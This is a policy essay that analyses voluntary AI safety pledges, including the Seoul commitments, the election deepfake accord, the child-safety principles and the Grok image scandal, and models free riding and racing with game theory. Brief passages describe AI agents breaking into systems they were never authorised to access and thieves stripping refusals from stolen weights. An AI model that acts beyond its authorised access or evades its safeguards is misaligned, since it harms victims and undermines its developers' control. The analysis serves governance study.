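The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul in May 2024, mainly cover catastrophic risk. Each company promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and most of the duties depend on a threshold beyond which a risk is intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it.

For example, a company might decide that it will not tolerate a model that could guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. It must set out this threshold, explain how it chose it and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It then assesses the model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close the model comes to the threshold. If the model crosses it, the company adds mitigations. These might include training the model to refuse to give such guidance, filtering its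 answers, and guarding the weights so that nobody can steal them and remove the refusals. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can achieve this. The White House commitments contained no similar promise. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the signatories' promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

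The commitment is only as strict as its threshold, so it matters who sets it, and early accounts differed on this. Infosecurity Magazine wrote of "agreed-upon thresholds" that companies would define with governments and others. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, took the thresholds to be the points at which each company itself considers a risk intolerable.

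The text in AGORA supports Freshfields' reading. Thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including "as appropriate" the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, but a company can ask for input and then ignore it. Zhipu would therefore consult Beijing, G42 would consult Abu Dhabi and Mistral would consult Paris, and nothing in the text requires them to set the same threshold. Thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined, but this helps only where such agreements exist.

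At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop proposals for shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would let outsiders hold every signatory to the same standard. But the nations agreed only to develop proposals, and the companies' duty to publish their own thresholds did not depend on the result.

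The company also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. A note to the text says that this "should be possible to assess", but doesn't say who should be able to do so. A developer with a finished model and impatient customers has an incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is low enough. It could also change the threshold, as long as it explained the change publicly. The text doesn't say what a company may do when a rival goes ahead with a dangerous model, though some developers have added clauses about this to their own frameworks.

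Outsiders would struggle to confirm even perfect compliance, because a company that cancels a model for being too dangerous looks the same from outside as one that cancels a model for performing badly. The signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking adherence to the framework, so a company could keep this promise by writing that none do.

Another weakness is the scope, which is limited to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this leaves out a model slightly behind the leader, even if it could do great harm. The text also doesn't define "deploy", so it is unclear whether using a model only inside the company counts.

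These objections concern the judgements that the pledge leaves to companies. Its paperwork is easy to check because each signatory had to publish a framework by the next summit. Outside reviewers have since scored the frameworks, but even a high score only rates a company's plans and can't show that the company would stop if stopping were expensive.

### The 2024 election accord

The election accord has a useful record because its signatories had three chances to report what they had done. Companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, in a year when more than 40 countries held elections. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say or do, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote.

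The signatories accepted eight duties:

1. Develop technology to limit the risks, such as watermarks and detection tools.
2. Assess their models to understand how people might abuse them for election fakes.
3. Seek to detect such content on their platforms.
4. Seek to respond appropriately to what they detect.
5. Share good practice, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
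7. Keep engaging with civil society groups and academics.
8. Support efforts to educate the public.

Most of these duties require effort, so a platform that looks for fakes and finds none has arguably complied, as has one that detects a fake and decides it is appropriate to leave it up. Many of the examples follow phrases such as "this might include". The scope is also narrow. The definition leaves out written text, and the accord excludes models meant for research or mainly for sale to other businesses.

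The Munich Security Conference, which coordinates the signatories, lists 27 companies. OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Stability AI make tools that can generate fakes, while Meta, TikTok, Snap and X run platforms where fakes spread. Watermarking needs both groups. The list also includes ARM, which designs computer processors, and the security company McAfee. X signed, but xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is not on the list. According to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, vague duties and the lack of binding requirements probably helped attract such a varied group.

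Six months later, experts and policymakers told CyberScoop that companies had kept some commitments, failed on others and were not open enough about either (*Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics*). The fullest review is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that had praised the accord at its launch. The review draws on replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates for the accord's website that September, and replies to the center's own request in December.

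Warner, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the companies and got information from 85% of them. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's own website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. The companies evidently felt more pressure from Warner's letter than from their promise of transparency. Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the three rounds, companies covered on average about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

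Many answers gave little detail. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", without saying what the teams did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence that it worked with others, but gave no examples.

The reviewers accepted every claim as true, so their ratings measure reporting as much as conduct. The Brennan Center's methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows that 65.5% of the ratings for a commitment not met went to companies that had filed no report, though such companies might have done excellent work. The rest went to companies whose reports skipped that commitment. Google received two different ratings for educating the public because it gave Warner details, including €25 million for media literacy, while its website update mentioned only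 that it supported such efforts. The reviewers also applied less scrutiny where the accord used non-binding language, which was fair to the companies but made it easier to earn a good rating on vaguer commitments.

The outcome of the elections doesn't show whether the accord worked either. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) partly credits AI developers and public policy with protecting the vote. They may deserve that credit, but the fakes might have had little effect even without a pledge. The accord had no agreed measures of progress that could help distinguish these explanations.

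The companies had accepted the duties only "through 2024". Before the 2026 American midterm elections, Warner wrote to companies again and said that voluntary promises were no longer enough, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that companies were taking different approaches. OpenAI described its watermarks and had decided to refuse political advertising, Microsoft did not appear to have updated its earlier plans, and xAI had no clear election policies. Some companies could still have published plans closer to the vote. But a pledge about a recurring problem needs a renewal date, because elections continue after the pledge expires.

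### Child safety and image-based sexual abuse

The child-safety principles of April 2024 have a better reporting system than the election accord, because every signatory agreed to report its progress regularly. The child-protection organisation Thorn developed them with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The principles cover the whole life of a model. Companies promise to keep child abuse material out of training data, test whether the model can produce it, host and release models responsibly, and keep abusive tools off their services.

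*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) contains the first annual report for eight of the companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three smaller companies, Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, had already been reporting every quarter. A company could answer a survey, link to a report it had already published, or do both. Thorn didn't audit any of the answers, and it compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed. The report includes such a comparison on cleaning training data for each of the three smaller companies, but not for Anthropic, Google or Meta.

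Even so, the reports contain facts that the public would not otherwise have, and readers can use them to ask each company more specific questions the following year. Google said it found child abuse material in training datasets in 2025, before training began, and reported it to the American clearing house for such cases. Anthropic said it was still setting up a system to match images against lists of known abuse material. Mistral described the classifiers that filter its data but declined to disclose how well they work.

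The first year also showed how drafters can use experience to correct a conduct rule. Thorn's summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, but that some of the methods were inadequate. Ordinary filters for adult content can miss signs specific to child abuse. Even a model trained on clean data may combine harmless pictures of children with adult sexual content. Almost no openly released models used marks of origin, and Thorn had yet to see meaningful safeguards against people using AI agents to automate sexual extortion. Drafters can turn findings like these into better duties within a year, but they can't use the same trial and error to improve a rule on engineered pandemics.

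This pledge, however, is harder for outsiders to check than most conduct pledges. The law limits who may handle child abuse material, so an independent tester can't simply try to generate it and count the failures. Thorn calls for partnerships with governments that would make such tests lawful. Until those exist, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to report, much as it does for weapons risks.

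The White House (2024) announced commitments on 12 September 2024 to combat image-based sexual abuse, which means creating or sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. This abuse disproportionately affects women, children and LGBTQI+ people. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to source training data responsibly and protect it from abusive images, to test their models repeatedly during development, and to remove nude images from training data. Common Crawl, which supplies data, accepted only the first duty. The third applies "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", so each company decides whether it has that duty. The caveat allows for models that may need some nude images for medicine or art, but the drafters could have listed those uses.

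The same announcement names Google and Meta, though neither accepted any of the three duties, so a hurried reader could easily count them as signatories. The White House listed things they were already doing, such as Meta's removal of about 63,000 Instagram accounts linked to sexual extortion. The 19th quotes Brandie Nonnecke, a technology-policy researcher, who compared voluntary commitments to an exam that companies set for themselves. It also quotes Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech, who pointed out that nobody could enforce the commitments and few people had the resources to follow up on them.

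Companies and campaign groups published a separate set of principles on the same day. The National Network to End Domestic Violence's *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) names Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Discord among the first signatories. X is not on that list, but The 19th reported later in September that X had also signed.

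### Whether conduct pledges are easier to enforce

The events of January 2026 seem at first to confirm that conduct pledges are easier to enforce. Users of Grok, which is built into X, were generating sexualised images of women and children from simple text prompts. Many of the images were public, so the failure was impossible to hide. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator and California each opened an investigation (AFP, *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images*, 2026). On 14 January X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

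But the pressure came from governments with legal powers, and from public anger. X had reportedly signed principles against this kind of abuse sixteen months earlier. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed*, xAI had also signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which committed it to identifying risks that include child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Neither commitment prevented the images, and a promise to identify a risk doesn't oblige a company to remove the feature that creates it.

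The visibility of the harm did help people check the fix. *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* reports a test on 16 January by NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, which found that Grok would still strip people down to a bikini in the United States. NCOSE is not neutral, but anyone with an account could have repeated its test. Nobody outside a developer could check as quickly whether a new safeguard had reduced pandemic risk below a threshold.

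Conduct pledges cover harms that are easier to see, but seeing the harm doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. If a fake video of a candidate spreads, an accuser still has to find out which tool made it, whether the pledge covers that tool, and whether the company failed to "seek" to stop it. Missing reports make this harder. By contrast, if a catastrophic-risk pledge sets a deadline for publishing a framework, a company that misses the deadline has clearly breached the pledge, even if no harm occurs.

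Because the harm from misconduct is visible, the drafters of a conduct pledge can promise a result that outsiders can measure, such as how often a standard set of prompts produces a forbidden image. A catastrophic-risk pledge has no result that can be measured safely, and complaints would come only after the catastrophe, so its drafters have to specify the tests, who sees the findings and what decisions follow.

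### Stolen weights and intruding agents

Some duties, such as protecting model weights, guard against catastrophe but can fail in ways that outsiders notice. The Seoul signatories made this promise twice, once as existing best practice and again among the mitigations that keep risks below a threshold. Stolen weights bear directly on catastrophic risk because the thief can remove the model's refusals and run it beyond the developer's control. But the theft is a single event with a date, which makes it more like a conduct failure than a slowly growing risk.

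Thefts are poor evidence of whether a developer has complied. A thief who plans to use the model weights secretly won't announce the theft, and the developer may never notice it. A company with excellent security might still lose its weights to a determined government, while a careless one might go years without a theft. The Seoul text calls for investment in safeguards, so a theft wouldn't prove that a company had broken its pledge. Theft also creates the weakest-safeguard problem. If several developers have equally capable models, a thief needs to steal only one, so the others' spending on security protects the public less than it would if every developer had invested as much.

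Intrusions by AI agents into outside systems are a more promising source of evidence. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Bernard notes that recent agentic models are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. When an agent breaks into a system that its developer never authorised it to access, the developer has lost some control over it, and the victim has server logs and a reason to complain. Such intrusions can be small enough to survive and frequent enough for developers to learn from, while rules on catastrophic risk usually lack evidence of this kind.

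The victim may not know whose agent it was, however. The records that would show this are often on the developer's computers, and the developer has little to gain by volunteering them. The Seoul text requires companies to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments, but doesn't specifically require them to report an incident or warn a victim. A signatory whose agent broke into a hospital's network could say nothing in public and still argue that it had kept the pledge, especially if the intrusion fell short of a threshold the signatory had set for itself.

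A duty to report every intrusion would close that gap, but readers would have to interpret the totals carefully. If reported intrusions fell by half in a year, the agents might have become better behaved or harder to catch.

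## Working out who gains by signing and not complying

A developer decides whether to sign a pledge and then whether to keep it, and it may have good reasons to sign the pledge and then break it. A small game with invented numbers shows when that happens.

### Six developers and a shared benefit

Six developers can each test their models thoroughly before release, at a cost of 10 units. When one does, a scandal becomes less likely and the public trusts AI a little more, which is worth 4 units to every developer, including the one that ran the tests. If all six comply, each receives 24, pays 10 and nets 14. If nobody complies, each nets 0.

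If one developer stops testing while the other five continue, it receives 20 and pays nothing, so it nets 20 instead of 14, and the other five drop to 10 each. Stopping gains a developer 6 whatever the others do, because complying means paying 10 to get 4 back. A developer that complied alone would net −6. If each developer looks only at its own return, all six stop testing and get 0, although all six would have preferred the 14 they would each get if everyone complied. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, because nobody can stop a company that paid nothing from enjoying it.

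In this example, signing the pledge raises a developer's payoff by 5, perhaps through good publicity and access to officials. A signatory can satisfy the pledge's wording without doing any serious testing, and doing so lowers its payoff by 1. The table compares the developer's choices. It leaves out the benefit from other developers' compliance because that benefit is the same whichever choice the developer makes.

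| Choice | No pledge | Pledge | Pledge, and slowing down loses customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and do not comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and tick the boxes | n/a | 4 | 4 |
| Comply in full, after signing if there is a pledge | −6 | −1 | −7 |

Under a pledge, a developer's payoff is 5 higher from tick-box compliance than from real compliance. Outsiders can close this gap by catching some cheats and imposing a loss on them. Real compliance then has the higher payoff only if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss on detection is at least 5. If outsiders catch half of all cheats, the loss has to be at least 10, and if they catch one in ten, it has to be at least 50.

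The last column adds a competitive loss of 6, for customers who go to a rival while the developer is still testing. The gap between ticking the boxes and complying grows to 11, and so does the threshold. If a company's loss from public embarrassment is never more than 20, then to deter cheating, outsiders would have to catch at least 25% of cheats without the competitive loss and at least 55% with it.

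But reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee compliance, because a developer can also leave the pledge. In the middle column, an expected penalty of 5 leaves a signatory that cheats with −1, the same as an honest one, while a company that never signed gets 0. Strict enforcement would therefore leave this pledge with no signatories. Complying is the best of the three choices only if signing is worth more than 6, or more than 12 with the competitive loss included. Drafters who raise the expected penalty for cheating may also have to make honest membership more valuable.

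### What the game assumes

The game has six identical developers that care only about profit and choose once. Each developer's compliance adds the same amount, whatever the others do. Outsiders never accuse an honest signatory by mistake. The competitive loss is always 6. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because a developer loses customers only to rivals that don't slow down.

Suppose instead that a developer loses 6 if none of its five rivals comply, nothing if they all do, and a proportionate amount in between. The threshold is then 5 when every rival complies and rises by 1.2 for each one that doesn't. Let the expected penalty for cheating be 8 and the benefit of signing 10, which is enough to keep everyone in the pledge. A developer now does best to comply unless three or more rivals cheat. Universal compliance and universal cheating could each last indefinitely, and which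 one happens depends on what the developers expect of one another.

The assumption that benefits add up suits accidents better than misuse, where the danger depends mostly on the developer with the weakest safeguards. In the extreme case, the full benefit of 24 arrives only if all six comply. A developer whose five rivals comply would then gain 14 by joining them, so it has no reason to free ride. But if even one rival cheats, the developer's spending is wasted. The main purpose of a pledge in this case is to assure each developer that the others will comply.

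### Group size

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. His argument applies most clearly when members divide a benefit between them. Adding a seventh developer to the game above, however, wouldn't change what any developer gains by not complying, because each developer's compliance would still be worth 4 to everyone.

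Suppose each developer's testing costs it 10 and is worth 24 to the whole industry, shared equally among the companies. With two companies, each gets back 12 from its own testing, so both test without any pledge. With three, each gets back only 8, so each does better by leaving the testing to the others. With 24, each gets back only 1. Companies that cheat are also easier to spot in a small group.

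If the companies are unequal, and one developer has half the market and receives half the benefit, it gets 12 from its own testing and will test even if no one else does, while the smaller companies free ride. Its good record would then be little evidence of whether the pledge works. Olson's remedy was a benefit that goes only to members who contribute. Good publicity on signing day isn't such a benefit, because companies that sign and don't comply get it too.

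### The threat of regulation

A government can make failure expensive by threatening to legislate. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement. If they fail to agree, there is some probability of a law. To use invented figures again, suppose the law would cost the company 20 and has a 50% chance of passing. The company should accept any agreement that costs it less than 10. If the chance falls to 10%, it should accept only one that costs less than 2.

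Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off, and pollution generally falls more when a law is more likely. With several companies, free riding can make an agreement less likely, because each company would like the others to do enough to prevent the law.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows that an agreement can survive free riding. In its example, two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and will tax both companies if they miss the target. If both take part, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one does, it has to cut 4 units and earns 84, while the other still earns 100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with 64.

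A company that expects the other to take part prefers to stay out, because it then gets 100 instead of 96. If it expects the other to stay out, it prefers to take part, because it then gets 84 instead of 64. So one company does all the work needed to meet the target, and the other free rides. In the general model with many companies, a group of participants likewise meets the target while the rest do nothing. The industry earns more than it would under the tax, but society pays more for the same reduction because too few companies share the work.

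The result also depends on how much the regulator demands. If the target is 12 units, a lone participant earns 36, the same as it would under the tax. It no longer gains by taking part alone, so both companies staying out becomes another stable outcome.

Two features of the model make it an optimistic guide to AI pledges. First, a willing company in the model can make up for an unwilling one by cutting its own pollution further, but an AI developer can't make up for a rival's weak safeguards against misuse by doubling the strength of its own. Second, the regulator can measure total emissions, so everyone knows whether the voluntary effort has failed and the tax is due, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of the total risk from frontier models.

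The threat also has to be believable. Segerson's (2018) review of the research notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best alongside a strong threat of regulation. About two weeks before the six companies signed the Accord, President Trump said that the US already had guardrails for AI (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Under these models, companies that believed him had little reason to accept expensive duties to avoid a federal law, though they might still have worried about state laws or a later Congress.

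### Racing with less caution

The competitive loss in the worked game was set arbitrarily at 6. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the race itself creates the pressure to cut corners.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

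In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. Against this, it faces extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n* in a race with *n* teams. Teams cut safety until the gain and the cost balance, at

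*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60% risk. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because skill then decides the race more than corner-cutting does. The inputs are invented, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but the direction of each effect is useful. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry among more companies also shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises.

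Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams know either their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety, and a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) doubt that AI development must be a race with one finish line and a very large prize for crossing it first. It could be a continuing race to stay ahead, and companies that arrive later sometimes do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes. If being first is worth little, a company gains little by cutting corners to get there. But the paper argues that even a moderate advantage from being first can lead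 companies to spend less on safety than they would like, because each reduction by one company pushes the others to follow.

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the worked game:

- a large shared gain when everyone cooperates (14 each)
- a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone (6)
- a small advantage for a developer that cheats while others cooperate (20 instead of 14)
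- a large shared loss when everyone cheats (each gets 0, which could be much worse)
- high trust between developers

Trust has no numerical value here because it concerns what developers expect of one another. In the basic game it wouldn't help, since a developer certain that its rivals would comply would still gain 6 by cheating. Trust becomes decisive once penalties are large enough that a developer does better by complying whenever most others comply. Campaigns to build trust between developers may therefore achieve little unless somebody also reduces the gain from cheating.

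Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies want only profit. They don't believe this is true, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling, since people who expect companies to behave selfishly may give them less reason to do otherwise.

### Commitments with sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model signing, cheating and punishment together in a race between two companies developing AI over many rounds. Unsafe development is faster and avoids the cost of safe development, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything the company taking the risk has earned.

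In the model, if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, companies choose safety without encouragement when the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, they do better as a group by taking the risk. Between those two levels, they would all be better off developing safely, but the pressure of the race leads them to develop unsafely.

The companies can then agree to develop safely, and each follows one of five strategies:

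- sign and comply, but leave punishment to others
- sign, comply and punish a partner that cheats
- sign and cheat
- refuse to sign and take risks openly
- refuse to sign but develop safely anyway

The two kinds of honest signatory develop safely only if the other company signs too. Punishment slows the company that cheats and may also slow the company that punishes it. Over time, companies tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

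When punishment hurts the cheat much more than the punisher, companies that openly take risks dominate at low risk. Signatories that punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the middle risk range, and companies that develop safely without signing take over as the risk rises further. When punishing hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies sign and cheat. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

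A rule that punishes all unsafe development, whether or not the company has signed a pledge, can stop companies from taking risks that would benefit them as a group. Voluntary signing avoids this because a company that wants to take risks can say so and decline to sign. Signing also helps honest companies tell a cautious partner from an openly reckless one.

This is weaker support for today's AI pledges than the paper's title might suggest. Han and colleagues say that signing must expose a company to real sanctions, which joint AI pledges usually lack. The sanctions requirement makes their proposal closer to law than to an ordinary voluntary code. The model also assumes that a company learns when its partner cheats, and that a disaster ruins only the company that took the risk. The second assumption explains how a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as low. That risk might be acceptable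 if the worst outcome were a bankrupt developer, but not if it were a pandemic.

### People playing the race

In experiments, people often don't calculate the way companies are assumed to in models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers play a similar race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

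The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds were then about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal.

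The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely if both had been safe in the previous round, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The players weren't running companies and had no pledge to sign. Still, the result fits the version of the worked game in which one developer's cheating makes cheating more attractive to the next.

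Using AI models to play the managers would be cheaper. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same race with frontier language models as players, and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed extreme policies and varied less than people did, so a simulated industry could give a misleading picture of a real one.

### The argument from self-interest

These models would matter less if careless developers mainly hurt themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued this in September 2026 when he rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. He added that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).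 He thinks trust will set one developer's agents apart from another's, and that a company that neglects it will fall behind.

Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which Meta delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking rivals to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other companies could simply do so too.

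To include this argument in the worked game, suppose thorough testing also brings a developer 7 in extra sales and avoided lawsuits. With its share of 4 from the common benefit, the developer gains 11 at a cost of 10, so it would test thoroughly even without a pledge. If slowing down costs it another 6, it needs more than 12 from sales and avoided lawsuits for testing to be worthwhile. Zuckerberg and his critics therefore disagree mainly about the size of these private rewards, which vary greatly between kinds of harm.

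| Harm | Would the customer object? | Would liability make the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's files | Yes, at once | Often, unless the contract excludes it |
| A chatbot gives wrong advice that sounds right | Only if the customer finds out | Rarely, because the cause is hard to prove |
| A user makes a fake nude of a classmate | No, the product did what the customer wanted | Perhaps, if the victim can identify the tool and afford to sue |
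| An agent helps its user break into a hospital's network | No, for the same reason | Perhaps, if investigators can trace the agent |
| A model helps someone start a pandemic | No, for the same reason | Only up to what the developer can pay |
| A developer loses control of a model before release | There is no customer yet | Only up to what the developer can pay |

Self-interest works well in the first row and badly in most of the others. The third, fourth and fifth rows pose a problem for Zuckerberg's argument because he uses "alignment" to mean doing what the user asks, and a model that helps a criminal is perfectly aligned in that sense.

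Askell and colleagues anticipated most of these gaps in 2019. Market pressure depends on customers knowing how safe a product is, but the safety of a complex AI system is hard to judge, and even the developer may be overconfident. Many of the people harmed never bought the product, like a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. And a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it pays at most a tenth, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

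Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Zuckerberg relies on two of those three. He may be right that they can grow stronger, but lawsuits are slow. Thomas reports that Meta had recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The sum shows that liability can become expensive, but the settlement came long after children had started using the products.

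The Muse delay is evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down alone. It doesn't show whether several months was enough, or whether Meta would wait as long for a danger that its customers would never notice. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places Zuckerberg's view close to that of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who wants AI developers to move at full speed. Meta and Nvidia both signed the Accord two weeks later. Signing was broadly consistent with those views, since the Accord mostly calls for each company to put its own controls in order.

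### When one accident hurts every developer

A more collective version of the argument is that developers share a reputation. If one company's agent shuts down a power grid, customers may cancel contracts with every developer, because few customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Legislators may not tell them apart either, and a law written in response to one company's accident would bind the others too. Careful developers therefore have a selfish reason to care how their rivals behave.

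Shared reputation doesn't remove the temptation to free ride, though, because it is part of what makes testing a public good. Suppose an accident anywhere in the industry would cost each of the six developers 40, and thorough testing by any one of them lowers the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. That testing is then worth 4 to every developer, the same figure as in the worked game. The developer that tests pays 10 and gains 4, while its rivals gain another 20 between them. Testing would pay for itself only if an accident cost each developer at least 100.

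A shared reputation can even weaken the private incentive that Zuckerberg relies on. If customers blame the whole industry, a careless developer bears only part of the blame for its own accident, and a careful one gets little credit for avoiding accidents. The careless developer suffers more when customers know who was at fault, and its careful rivals may gain business. Clear attribution of accidents would therefore strengthen each developer's incentive to be careful, at least for accidents that a company can survive.

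*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers can have a reason to race even when a catastrophe would destroy all of them. If a developer expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or a rival builds the dangerous system, the catastrophe does not affect its decision about who should go first. Its only remaining concern is that the rival will build the system first.

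Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a less gloomy conclusion by modeling two companies that can watch and respond to each other. Each chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower rate. When the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high, because racing is then no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, so two companies could keep racing even though a stable alternative exists.

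The risk of disaster at which restraint becomes more profitable than racing can be very high. Suppose that racing would increase each company's profits by 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would increase them by 10%. By the paper's formula, the pair earns more from restraint only if racing carries a risk equivalent to about a 10% chance each year of losing everything. This threshold is based only on the companies' profits. Members of the public, who would share the disaster but not the profits, would presumably want restraint at a far lower risk.

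Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and the longer the delay, the more tempting it is to abandon restraint. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, warn that knowledge makes racing more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what they learn about rivals. They can use knowledge only to judge how much they might gain by cutting corners. Companies that can respond can also use it to answer a rival that speeds up. Sharing news about capabilities could therefore be harmful among developers that have no way to hold one another to a pledge, but useful among those that do.

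## Choosing members and entry terms: lessons from other industries

Drafters can write a strict pledge for a few developers or a loose one for many. Suppose, for illustration, that five leading developers account for 70% of the risk of a serious accident and fifteen smaller ones account for the rest. If the five sign a strict pledge and each cuts its risk by 80%, total risk falls by 56%. If all twenty sign a loose pledge and each cuts its risk by 20%, total risk falls by only 20%. A criminal who wants to misuse a model, however, could choose among fifteen unprotected developers under the strict pledge, or twenty weakly protected ones under the loose pledge. The strict pledge is therefore better against misuse only while the outsiders' models are less capable than the members'.

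These calculations assume that members keep their promises. Other industries have run voluntary schemes for decades, and economists have measured what members did in a few of them.
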